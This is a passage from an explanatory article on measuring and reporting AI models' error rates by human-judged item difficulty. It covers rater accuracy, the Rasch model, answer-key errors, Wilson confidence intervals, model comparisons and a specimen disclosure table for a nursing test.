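What raters know affects their estimates too. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions before rating them, and the judges expected fewer candidates to succeed on the questions they had got wrong. Some of this is presumably justified, since a question that an expert gets wrong probably is hard. But a gap in one rater's knowledge can also make a question look harder than it is. Raters can misjudge difficulty even when they know the candidates. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked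 26 teachers to predict their own pupils' results on a 50-question science test. The teachers' predictions were not very accurate for the class as a whole and were worse for the borderline pupils.

Discussion alone did not improve the estimates of Novaković's judges. After they discussed the first test, the correlation between their estimates and borderline candidates' results fell from 0.23 to 0.19. For the second test, they also saw how all the candidates had done on each question, and the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79. But judges who see results may copy them. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, on an exam for British doctors, cites research suggesting that Angoff judgments are close to random when judges lack such data and too dependent on it when they have it. For an AI test, the safest approach is to show raters how people did on practice items but not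 on the items they are rating.

### What mislabelled items do to the error rates

A few mislabelled items can badly distort the error rate on easy items, the row that matters most. Suppose a model fails 1% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, like model A in the invented table at the start, and a tenth of the items labelled easy are really hard. The reported error rate on easy items is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, almost five times the true figure. About four-fifths of the failures reported on easy items come from the mislabelled hard ones.

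Difficulty ratings could realistically mislabel one item in ten or more. Suppose an evaluator sorts items into three equal groups by rated difficulty, and the ratings correlate at 0.6 with true difficulty. If both follow a bell curve, 60% of the items in the easy group are actually easy, 30% are medium and 10% are hard. The share of hard items in the easy group rises to 16% at a correlation of 0.44, the figure for the medical lecturers' ratings, and falls to 3% at 0.8.

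The next table applies the 0.6 case to both invented models, assuming three groups of equal size:

| Difficulty level | Model A: true error rate | Model A: reported | Model B: true error rate | Model B: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 6.1% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Medium | 5% | 14.3% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Hard | 40% | 25.6% | 15% | 12.8% |

Model A is eight times as reliable as model B on easy items, but the reported figures make it look only about one and a half times as reliable. On medium items, model A fails half as often as B, but its reported error rate is higher than B's because the medium row includes so many of its failures on hard items.

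Rechecking the failures can correct much of the error in the easy row. In the simpler example, 1,000 items labelled easy would include 900 easy ones with 9 failures and 100 hard ones with 40 failures. If careful reviewers found and removed the 40 hard items that the model failed, 9 failures would remain among 960 items, or 0.9%. As in the original rating, the reviewers should see the failures mixed with successes. It also helps to have people from the chosen group try the failed items, which is feasible because there are only 49.

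### The Rasch model

The third check is whether the ratings predict which items AI models fail. For this, an evaluator needs a measure of how hard each item is for models, and the simplest good one is the Rasch model, the version of item response theory that Sun and colleagues used for their 25 tests. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on a model's ability θ minus the item's difficulty b:

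P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The formula is easier to use as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(θ − b). If you divide a model's odds on one item by its odds on another, its ability cancels out and only the difference in difficulty remains. So if one item is two units harder than another, the odds of success on it are about 7.4 times lower for every model. Likewise, the difficulty cancels out when you compare two models on one item. *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that this is why researchers can compare models that have answered different items from the same calibrated set.

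The Rasch model also assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for all AI models, which is false if one is good at mathematics but bad at programming and another is the opposite. Even so, it can fit real tests well. According to its page on SWE-bench Verified, the lab fitted a Rasch model to most of the results of 134 systems on the 500 repairs and tested it on the rest. About 94% of the time, the Rasch model gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure.

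An evaluator who has a difficulty b for every item can calculate the rank correlation between b and the human ratings. A developer with results for only one model can instead use logistic regression to estimate how much the odds of success change from one rated level to the next. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (2026) does this for physics problems. The difficulty labels predicted the results, but each step up had a smaller effect at higher levels. The paper also groups repeated runs of the same problem, because treating ten attempts at one problem as evidence from ten problems would make the result look too certain.

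### NIST's results and the Dutch puzzles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a comparison of this kind in its February 2026 report AI 800-3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) analysed the results of 22 leading language models on the tests GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It used a generalized linear mixed model, a family of methods that includes versions of the Rasch model, to estimate how hard each question was for the AI models.

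On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, these estimates were weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had chosen. Questions labelled "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert" all had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. Difficulty varied more by subject, with chemistry questions harder than physics or biology questions.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, offers two possible explanations. Different questions may be difficult for people and for models, or the writers' labels may be inaccurate even for people. NIST doesn't choose between them, and the models' results alone can't show which is right. Finding out requires the second check, in which suitable people answer the questions. If the labels predict people's results but not the models', the first explanation is right. If they predict neither, the labels are inaccurate.

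The narrow range of difficulty may be a third reason. GPQA-Diamond has no easy questions in the ordinary sense, and Benton's results suggest that people struggle to rank questions of fairly similar difficulty.

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, found a much clearer relationship. Their test consists of 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one word. One puzzle, for example, has clues to a football coach, a drink and a profession, and the answer is *advocaat*. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle, so the study compares models with measured human difficulty rather than with ratings. These are some of the results, with the number of puzzles in brackets:

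| Model | Solved by no one (43) | By one person (47) | By two (53) | By all three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 Chat | 4.7% | 11.3% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

Models' accuracy generally rises with the number of people who solved the puzzle, though less regularly for small models such as Fietje. The trend appears even though the measure is so rough that one person's bad guess can move a puzzle to a different column. Familiar answers were easier for both people and models, which probably explains part of the trend.

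With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that defeated all three people. Its odds of success were about 8.0 times higher in the last column than in the first without reasoning, and about 7.7 times higher with it. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 8.2. Although Sol's odds ratio barely changed, the gap between its success rates in the two columns fell from 41 percentage points without reasoning to 23 with it. The Rasch model predicts this pattern when ability rises and the difference in difficulty stays the same, because success rates bunch up near 100%. An evaluator who looks only at percentages could wrongly conclude that human difficulty has stopped predicting a strong model's errors.

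### Other comparisons

The largest comparison gives results closer to NIST's. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch model to public results from thousands of language models on well-known tests. It compared the resulting difficulty estimates with school grades, experts' ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of questions and answers. Most correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The highest moderate correlations included 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correlation for the same measure was −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems, but the study used only problems from MATH's hardest level.

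Two of the mismatched items show why such results are hard to interpret. One, labelled as third-grade science, asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was among the hardest tenth of its test for the models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. This looks like a real difference between people and models. The other, labelled as postgraduate, asks for a distinctive feature of "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering". It was among the easiest tenth, but one answer option mentions "short, intense plasma pulses", so a person who had never heard of the technique could guess it from the name. The label may well overstate how hard this question is for people too.

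Studies that measured how people performed mostly report a closer match between people and models. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between people's and models' scores across 19 combinations of task and language, but this compares whole tasks and doesn't show whether people and models fail the same items within a task. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) used sentences that readers tend to misunderstand at first, and found that the ranking of items by difficulty was closer to people's for larger models than for smaller ones.

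Measured difficulty doesn't always predict models' errors better than judged difficulty does. The human ratings in *RIDE* predicted errors about as well as the measured scores in *HUME*, and Dreyfuss and Raux found no relationship between ChatGPT's accuracy and measured difficulty in school mathematics. The range of difficulty, the kind of task and the quality of the labels all seem to matter, so an evaluator can't rely on a result from someone else's test.

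Evaluators also should not treat disagreement between people as a sign of difficulty. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of studies in which language models marked pupils' short answers, found that models were not reliably worse on questions where human markers disagreed. People may disagree because the marking instructions are vague, while a model may fail because of a child's spelling.

### Are ratings useless if they don't predict a model's errors?

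Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures of difficulty are poorly suited to studying language models. If they are right, a developer would spend thousands of dollars on ratings and get about the same error rate in every row. Readers could then predict which tasks the model will fail no better from the table than from the overall average.

But users need to know about this kind of mismatch. People tend to assume that a model will do better on work they find easy, as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did, so a company may stop checking simple jobs. If a table showed similar accuracy at every level of human-judged difficulty, the company could see that those jobs are no safer than the others. Using model-estimated difficulty would hide the problem, because the question about the rolling ball would be rated hard.

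This reply depends on the labels matching how hard people find the items, or at least how hard people expect them to be. If someone assigned the labels at random, model A's table would also be flat, with an error rate of about 10% in every row, even though the model is very reliable on easy items. The company would then pay for checks it doesn't need. A flat table is therefore worth publishing only with evidence that the ratings passed the first two checks.

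If the ratings did pass, they are still useful in several ways even when they don't predict the model's errors. The table still shows how often the model fails at work that people can do reliably, and it lets a buyer compare two models on that work. It can also help a manager divide work between staff and a model, as in Dreyfuss and Raux's example. But the ratings can't be used to forecast whether the model will fail a particular new task, and model-estimated difficulty is better for that.

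If the raters agree with each other but are wrong about how people perform, the ratings have fewer uses. They still record what people expect, and expectations determine which answers users bother to check. If nurses did the rating, a developer could honestly report "errors on items that nurses expected to be easy", but could not use the figures to compare the model's performance with that of nurses.

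If the raters don't agree on how difficult the items are, the breakdown by difficulty has no use, and the developer should report average accuracy and publish the item-level results. But if raters agree within groups, such as nurses and lawyers, and the disagreement is between the groups, the developer could report a separate table for each group.

Another problem with the objection is that ratings can predict errors too well. If the Rasch model fitted a test perfectly and the ratings matched its difficulties, anyone who knew those difficulties could work out an AI model's expected error rate at every level from its average on the test. A buyer learns something new from the breakdown when a model's errors depart from the common pattern, as with the two models that had equal totals on SWE-bench Verified but differed on the longer repairs.

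## How to calculate and read error rates by difficulty

Once every item has a difficulty rating and a mark, calculating the error rates takes only counting and division. But the evaluator has to make several choices that can change the figures, and readers need to know what those choices were.

### Setting the levels

The evaluator should decide where "easy" ends before running the model, because someone who has seen the results can move a boundary to improve them. If raters have estimated how many people in 100 would fail each item, easy could mean fewer than 10, medium 10 to 39, and hard 40 or more. In the invented table at the start, model A failed 5 of 500 easy items. If 40 of those items, including three that it failed, had ratings of 8 or 9, lowering the cut-off from 10 to 8 would move them to medium. That would leave 2 failures among 460 easy items and reduce the error rate from 1%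 to 0.4%.

Difficulty levels based on models' results would hide surprising errors on items that people find easy. For example, *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026), a set of tests in Chinese minority languages, classes a multiple-choice-style item as "very easy" if at least 12 of 14 models got it right and "very hard" if at most 2 did.

There is no single correct cut-off between difficulty levels, so the report should say how the evaluator chose the one it uses. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) sorts 30 languages into three tiers by digital support and likely training data. It states that the boundaries involve judgment, names the languages closest to the most doubtful boundary, and acknowledges that other cut-offs would be reasonable. A table of error rates by difficulty could include a similar note.

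Each level also needs enough items. SWE-bench Verified's band for repairs that take more than four hours has only three tasks, so it would make sense to merge it with the band below. Evaluators should make this decision, too, before they see the results.

### Refusals and guesses

Any item the model doesn't get right counts as an error, so the error rate and accuracy add up to 100%. The table should separate wrong answers from refusals and missing answers, since wrong answers are more dangerous. Of the 5,808 responses marked incorrect in *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean-language tests, 262 were missing or invalid and another 342 were responses to defective questions. About a tenth of the apparent errors were therefore not clear evidence of what the models didn't know.

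Guessing lowers error rates on multiple-choice items. If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, those guesses will be right about a quarter of the time. An error rate of 40% then means it didn't know the answer to about 53% of the items (40% divided by 0.75). With two options, the figure would be 80%. The difference is small on easy items, where an error rate of 1% becomes 1.3% with four options. But if the easy items are open-ended and the hard ones are multiple choice, the hard level will look easier for the model than it is.

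One solution is a score that corrects for chance, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Burkert and colleagues use it to measure how well models spot grammatical errors, and the best model reached only 0.36. For a difficulty table, publishing the ordinary error rate and stating how many items at each level are multiple choice is simpler. A standard correction can also be wrong, because a tempting wrong option can push a model's accuracy below chance.

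### Answer-key errors

An answer-key error is an official answer that is wrong or ambiguous, so a correct response may be marked wrong. These errors distort error rates most at the easy level, where real errors are rare. Suppose 2% of the keys at every level are wrong and the model is marked wrong on all of those items. Model A's error rate rises from 1% to 3.0% on easy items (2% plus 1% of the remaining 98%), but only from 40% to 41.2% on hard items. Model B's rate on easy items rises from 8% to 9.8%. Model B would then appear to make about three times as many errors as Model A on easy items, when it really makes eight times as many.

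Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, measured the effect on real tests. They took questions from 15 popular test sets, gave them to several leading models, and for nearly all the sets inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken. These are the results for the six mathematics sets, roughly from simplest to hardest:

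| Test set | Questions | Removed or corrected | Share of models' counted errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step arithmetic) | 159 | 9 | 90% |
| SingleEq | 109 | 9 | 93% |
| MultiArith | 174 | 6 | 89% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 30 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 300 | 27 | 48% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 5% |

On one-step arithmetic, nine out of ten counted errors came from faulty questions. After the cleaning, 24 models together made six errors on the 150 remaining questions, or about one in 600 answers. The trend in the last column isn't due only to difficulty, since the high school set also had far fewer faulty questions. Still, almost all the errors counted on easy items can be false if no one has audited the questions.

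The cleaning also confirmed that some errors were real, since each of the 24 models still got at least one of the cleaned GSM8K questions wrong. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are out of date, but the method still applies.

Later audits of GSM8K show how much the result depends on what the auditors look for. *KisMATH* (2025) checked questions where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the answer key, and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions in 1,000. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used statistics on 90 models' answers to choose questions for an expert to review. The expert found 16 invalid questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, such as an automatic grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". With those included, about 30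 of the first 100 questions were invalid, nearly all because of the grader.

A faulty grader distorts the easy row much as a faulty answer key does. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) distinguishes a model's true failure rate from the rate an imperfect AI judge reports. If a judge catches 95% of wrong answers but marks 1% of correct ones wrong, model A's 1% error rate on easy items becomes 0.95 × 1% + 0.01 × 99%, or 1.9%. Its 40% on hard items becomes 38.6%. Someone should therefore read every easy-item answer marked wrong, which is usually feasible because there are so few.

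Hard items need checking too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics tests. On the three that drew on existing exercises and exams or were of similar difficulty, they traced 148 of 152 audited "errors" to the test or its grader and four to the model. On four of the six tests, the audit covered only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so faults are presumably much less common among ordinary items.

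*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows how strong this selection can be. People have relabelled all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, an image recognition test. Judging by the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The figure is 61% among the images that every classifier in a group of 66 trained on ImageNet's labels got wrong. If an evaluator defines "hard" by models' failures, many of the items in the hard level will have wrong answer keys. Human ratings avoid this, but they leave some of the wrong keys in the easy row.

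Auditors, like raters, should see failures and successes mixed together. *From Small to Large* (2026) used an AI auditor to check 612 medical questions, including 107 that all twelve models had missed and 60 that all twelve had answered correctly. The auditor didn't know which were which. It flagged 136 questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the flags. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points and barely changed the ranking, but a shift of that size could be larger than the entire error rate on easy items.

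Evaluators with results from many models can also look for patterns that suggest a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flag an item when stronger models match its key less often than weaker ones do. They applied this to 114 models and seven tests, and an AI check judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. One item with a plainly wrong key came from a set called "Chat Easy". But no method based on disagreement can find a faulty item if all the models match the key. *Jais 3* (2026), which reports removing 5.3% of 69,168 items from Arabic tests, acknowledges this limit. Checking a random sample of successes is the best protection against it.

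### Confidence intervals

A buyer wants to know how a model will do on new work, but a test contains only a sample of possible tasks. Keller and colleagues call accuracy on the test items "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". A difficulty table is mostly useful for estimating generalized accuracy, so every error rate should come with a confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result.

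The usual formula for a 95% interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed error rate and n is the number of items. For model A's easy items, it gives 0.1% to 1.9%. The formula works badly when errors are rare. If a model makes no errors, the interval is 0% to 0%, even though the model could still fail on other items. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

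Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate p that satisfies

|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The difference is that the expected amount of chance variation comes from the possible true rate p instead of the observed rate r, so it doesn't vanish when r is zero. For the invented models, the Wilson intervals are:

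| Difficulty level | Items | Model A: error rate | Model A: 95% interval | Model B: error rate | Model B: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.3% | 8% | 5.9% to 10.7% |
| Medium | 300 | 5% | 3.1% to 8.1% | 10% | 7.1% to 13.9% |
| Hard | 200 | 40% | 33.5% to 46.9% | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

So model A's error rate on easy work could be less than half or more than twice the published 1%, but it is still clearly lower than model B's.

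Difficulty levels with few tasks produce very wide confidence intervals. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) tested a model on shipping data and reports that the model answered all seven questions about anomalies correctly. The 95% Wilson interval for that result is 64.6% to 100%. The interval for Claude Opus 5's perfect score on SWE-bench Verified's three longest tasks is 44% to 100%.

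### Levels with no errors

When a model makes no errors, the useful figure is the highest error rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper limit:

| Easy items, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance that a model with a true error rate of 1% makes no errors |
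|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | less than 0.01% |

A perfect score on 50 easy items is weak evidence of reliability. Vendrow and colleagues say of their own smaller sets that 100 questions can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 0% from one of 1%.

To show that a model's error rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs at least 299 items with no errors, or 473 with one error. The evaluator should plan for some errors, because even a model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of answering 299 items without one. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 items with no errors, which is practical for short questions but not for tasks that take an expert an hour to check.

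Models answer many test items correctly almost every time. *MMGist* (2026) found that 12 models averaged more than 90% accuracy on nearly half of 23,250 items from tests with images. An evaluator who wants to measure rare errors should keep such items and add more. The report shouldn't rank models that make few or no errors, but it can still give an upper limit on each one's error rate.

### Related items and repeated runs

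These calculations assume that the items are independent, but many aren't, for example when ten questions are about one passage or the same question appears in several languages. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all ten wrong.

Suppose a model makes no errors on 500 easy items. If the items are unrelated, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.6%. If they are 125 families of four variants, and the model always gets a whole family right or wrong, there are only 125 independent results and the limit is 2.4%.

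Real tests usually fall between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval according to how strongly the results within each group are correlated. With results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was about 1.1 times the ordinary standard error for one reading test, 1.9 times for a multilingual mathematics test, and 3 times for another reading test. Miller also suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of items. With only a few groups, the adjusted interval is still too narrow, and Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the groups worked well.

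Repeated runs of the same item aren't independent either, so the evaluator should average the runs for each item before calculating the interval.

Whether extra runs are worthwhile depends on where the variation comes from. Keller and colleagues compared two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%. Results varied less from run to run on questions about simple tables than on questions about formal logic, but they varied more from one question to another. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic set, and extra questions would help more with the table set.

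### Comparing models

When two models take the same test, the evaluator should compare them item by item. On the 300 medium items, model A made 15 errors and model B made 30. If only these totals are available, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time between equally good models. Because the table includes three such comparisons, one per difficulty level, the evaluator needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5%. The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to set one. It divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives 1.7% here. The 2% is slightly above that, so the gap is not statistically significant after the correction.

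Item-level results can settle the question. Suppose both models failed the same 10 medium items, only A failed another 5, and only B failed another 20. The 10 shared failures don't help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 25 failures would be equally likely to be A's or B's, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 20 would happen only 0.4% of the time. The difference now easily passes the stricter threshold.

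Corrections matter more as the table grows. Ten models form 45 pairs, which makes 135 comparisons across three levels. Even if all ten were equally good, about seven comparisons would look significant at the 5% level by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore combines item-by-item comparison with a correction for the number of models. A developer can also avoid much of the problem by naming one or two comparisons in advance, such as the new model's error rate on easy items against its predecessor's.

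### Levels or a smooth curve?

A drawback of levels is that they put items rated 9 and 10 in different groups but items rated 10 and 39 in the same one. An alternative is to fit a curve, which uses every rating, needs no cut-offs, and gives an error rate for each rating. The simplest is a logistic curve, in which the odds of an error rise by the same factor with each step in difficulty.

But the curve's shape is an assumption, and it can mislead most about easy items. If model A's three levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the best-fitting logistic curve gives error rates of 0.7%, 6.1% and 39.2%, compared with the observed 1%, 5% and 40%. The curve lowers the rate on easy items by about a third because it has to rise smoothly to the much higher rate on hard items. Chance could explain a difference this small, but the same smoothing could hide a real cluster of surprising failures on easy items.

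A more flexible curve would fit the data better, but it would need more items and be harder to explain. The main result should therefore be a table of error rates by difficulty level. A curve is a useful supplement, particularly for checking whether the conclusions depend on the cut-offs between levels, and anyone with the ratings and item-level results can draw one.

### Applying the figures to one's own work

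The main use of the table is to estimate how a model will do on a different mix of tasks. A buyer estimates what share of their work is easy, medium and hard, multiplies each share by the model's error rate at that level, and adds the results. For a company whose work is 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, the expected error rates are:

- Model A: 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.55%
- Model B: 0.80 × 8% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 15% = 8.65%

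Both models scored 90% on the test, but model B would make more than twice as many errors as model A in this company. Allowing for chance in the test results, the plausible error rates are about 3% to 5% for A and 7% to 11% for B.

The calculation also shows that hard tasks, though only 5% of the company's work, would account for 2 of the 3.55 percentage points in model A's expected error rate. If staff can recognise hard tasks in advance and send only those to model B, the expected error rate drops to 2.3%.

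Buyers who are unsure of their mix of tasks should try several mixes. If hard tasks are 10% of the work and easy ones 75%, model A's expected error rate rises to 5.5% and model B's to 9%. Model A is still the better choice, but the company would need to plan for 50% more errors.

All of this assumes that the buyer's tasks resemble the test's within each difficulty level, which may well be false. Suppose 50 of the 500 easy items contain images, and all five of model A's easy errors are on those. Its error rate is then 10% on easy items with images and 0% on the rest. A company that processes only photographs would get ten times as many errors on easy work as the rate for all easy items would lead it to expect. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy items, most of the current models' errors did come from misreading images.

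The buyer's easy tasks may also be harder than the test's easy items, since each level covers a range of difficulty. Or the buyer's staff may call a task easy when the test's raters would have called it medium. The report should therefore include a few sample items from each level, and buyers should try the model on perhaps 100 of their own easy tasks. That is too few to measure a 1% error rate, but if the model fails 10 of them, the published 1% clearly doesn't apply to that buyer's tasks.

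Reweighting can't repair a test that selected its items because models failed them, either.

### A specimen disclosure

If the test consisted of questions about hospital nursing, a developer might report model A's results as follows. All the details are invented.

| Difficulty level | Items | Wrong answers | Refusals or no answer | Error rate (95% Wilson interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 4 | 1 | 1% (0.4% to 2.3%) |
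| Medium | 300 | 12 | 3 | 5% (3.1% to 8.1%) |
| Hard | 200 | 62 | 18 | 40% (33.5% to 46.9%) |
| All | 1,000 | 78 | 22 | 10% (8.3% to 12.0%) |

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raters | Five nurses with at least five years' experience rated every item independently, without seeing the answers or any model's results. |
| Question to raters | "Out of 100 newly qualified nurses with a calculator and ten minutes, how many would get this wrong?" |
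| Levels | Easy: fewer than 10. Medium: 10 to 39. Hard: 40 or more. The developer set these cut-offs before running the model. |
| Checks on ratings | Agreement between raters (G): 0.81. Correlation with the results of 40 newly qualified nurses on 50 random items: 0.66. |
| Items | Open questions in English, text only, on unrelated cases. Nobody selected items by whether models failed them. Three samples per level are in the appendix. |
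| Answer keys | Two pharmacists reviewed every failure and 200 random successes, mixed together. They removed 12 items and corrected 7 keys. Before this, the error rate on easy items was 2.2% (11 of 504). |
| Model settings | One run per item, standard reasoning effort, no tools, output limit of 8,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit. |
| Item-level results | Available to download with the individual ratings. |

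A developer who tests more models on the same items can reuse most of the second table. The answer keys need to be checked again for each new model, because it may fail items that nobody has reviewed.

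## Other ways to report more than an average

A developer could skip the difficulty ratings and publish only the item-level results, which are the final entry in the specimen disclosure. It could also group errors by something other than human-judged difficulty, or report how consistently the model succeeds. These alternatives differ in what a reader learns, how much they cost, how easily a developer can game them, and whether they need human raters.

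### Publishing every result

*Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI model's average score to an exam average published on its own, since nobody can check whether the questions work without results for each one. The group's later paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, takes up a 2023 request by Burnell and colleagues. It argues that evaluators should by default release each item, the test conditions, the model's response and the score, whenever law and ethics allow.

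To show this is feasible, the group built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry stores the original item separately from the exact input the model received, so readers can check whether two scores differ because of the prompt. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a second community archive that stores item-level results.

Such data can reveal faults that a table by difficulty would miss. One set of about 1,000 items in OpenEval is supposed to test simple deduction. In a typical item, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asked what Emily is afraid of. The group sorted the items by which models succeeded on them, and the clusters largely matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Success therefore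 seems to depend partly on a model's tendency to name certain animals. People would probably find all these items about equally easy, so a difficulty table would group them in one row.

Releasing the data takes little work because the model has already answered the items, and the evaluator only has to convert, check and upload the files. But a hospital manager choosing a model won't read 1,000 marked answers. Someone has to summarize them, and a summary by human-judged difficulty still requires people to rate how hard each item is.

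Full release is hard to manipulate because outsiders can recalculate every figure. The bigger risk is that the items leak into training data and models memorize the answers, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. The group replies that publishing items also helps developers filter them out of training data, and that evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access to verified researchers, or publish them after an embargo. These safeguards reduce the risk but limit or delay outside checks.

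A compromise would be to publish each item's number, difficulty ratings and mark, but not its text. Readers could then try other difficulty cut-offs or compare two models item by item, but they couldn't check the answer keys or rate the items again.

### Difficulty calculated from models' failures

An evaluator can calculate question difficulty without human raters by applying the Rasch model, or a more complex form of item response theory, to item-level results from many models. This can also make testing cheaper. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied the approach to 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety tests, and predicted a model's performance using only 1% to 3% of the questions.

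However, the estimates depend on having enough models. Exam boards often have thousands of candidates for each question, while AI tests usually have many items and few models. Stanford AIMS Lab cites LiveCodeBench, a programming test with 1,055 problems and results from 72 models, some of which attempted only the earlier problems. If 3 of 30 models fail an item, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate is 3.5% to 25.6%, so the item could be either easy or medium under the specimen's cut-offs.

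Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They simulated results using realistic difficulties and abilities from six popular tests, and checked how well four estimation tools worked under 18,000 conditions. Traditional tools could become unusable on large tests. Faster tools could handle large tests but could give unreliable item estimates and rankings if there were few models or if the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites their warning that item estimates are poor with 30 test takers, and follows their advice to run a similar simulation on one's own data.

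The two-parameter version needs even more models because it estimates both each item's difficulty and how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried it with 15 models, although the usual advice is to have at least 200. The calculation did not converge, and it produced difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2 on a scale where two units is a big difference. The simpler one-parameter version did converge and left the models' ranking unchanged.

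A difficulty scale built from models' failures can't show that models fail where people expect success, even if it draws on thousands of models. Suppose nearly everyone would get all 1,000 items in a test right, but 20 models all fail the same 100, which involve counting objects in pictures. By human-judged difficulty, every item is easy, and the models' error rate on easy items is 10%. By model-estimated difficulty, those 100 items count as hard because the models failed them, so the error rate is 0% on easy items and 100% on hard ones.

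The labels also change with the set of models. If newer models learn to count objects, the same 100 items become easier on the scale, and an older model's error rates change even though its answers haven't. A developer could exploit this by including several of its own earlier models. Items that the whole family fails would then look harder, and the new model's failures on them would look less surprising.

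*RankLLM* (2026) matched human judgments more closely, with its difficulty estimates reaching 90% consensus. It calculates difficulty and ability together, repeating the calculation until both settle. If agreement were always that high, human ratings would add little for most items, but the exceptions would include the surprising failures a buyer most needs to know about. NIST and Kordi and colleagues also found weak relationships, which suggests that agreement varies widely between tests.

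### Profiles of what tasks demand

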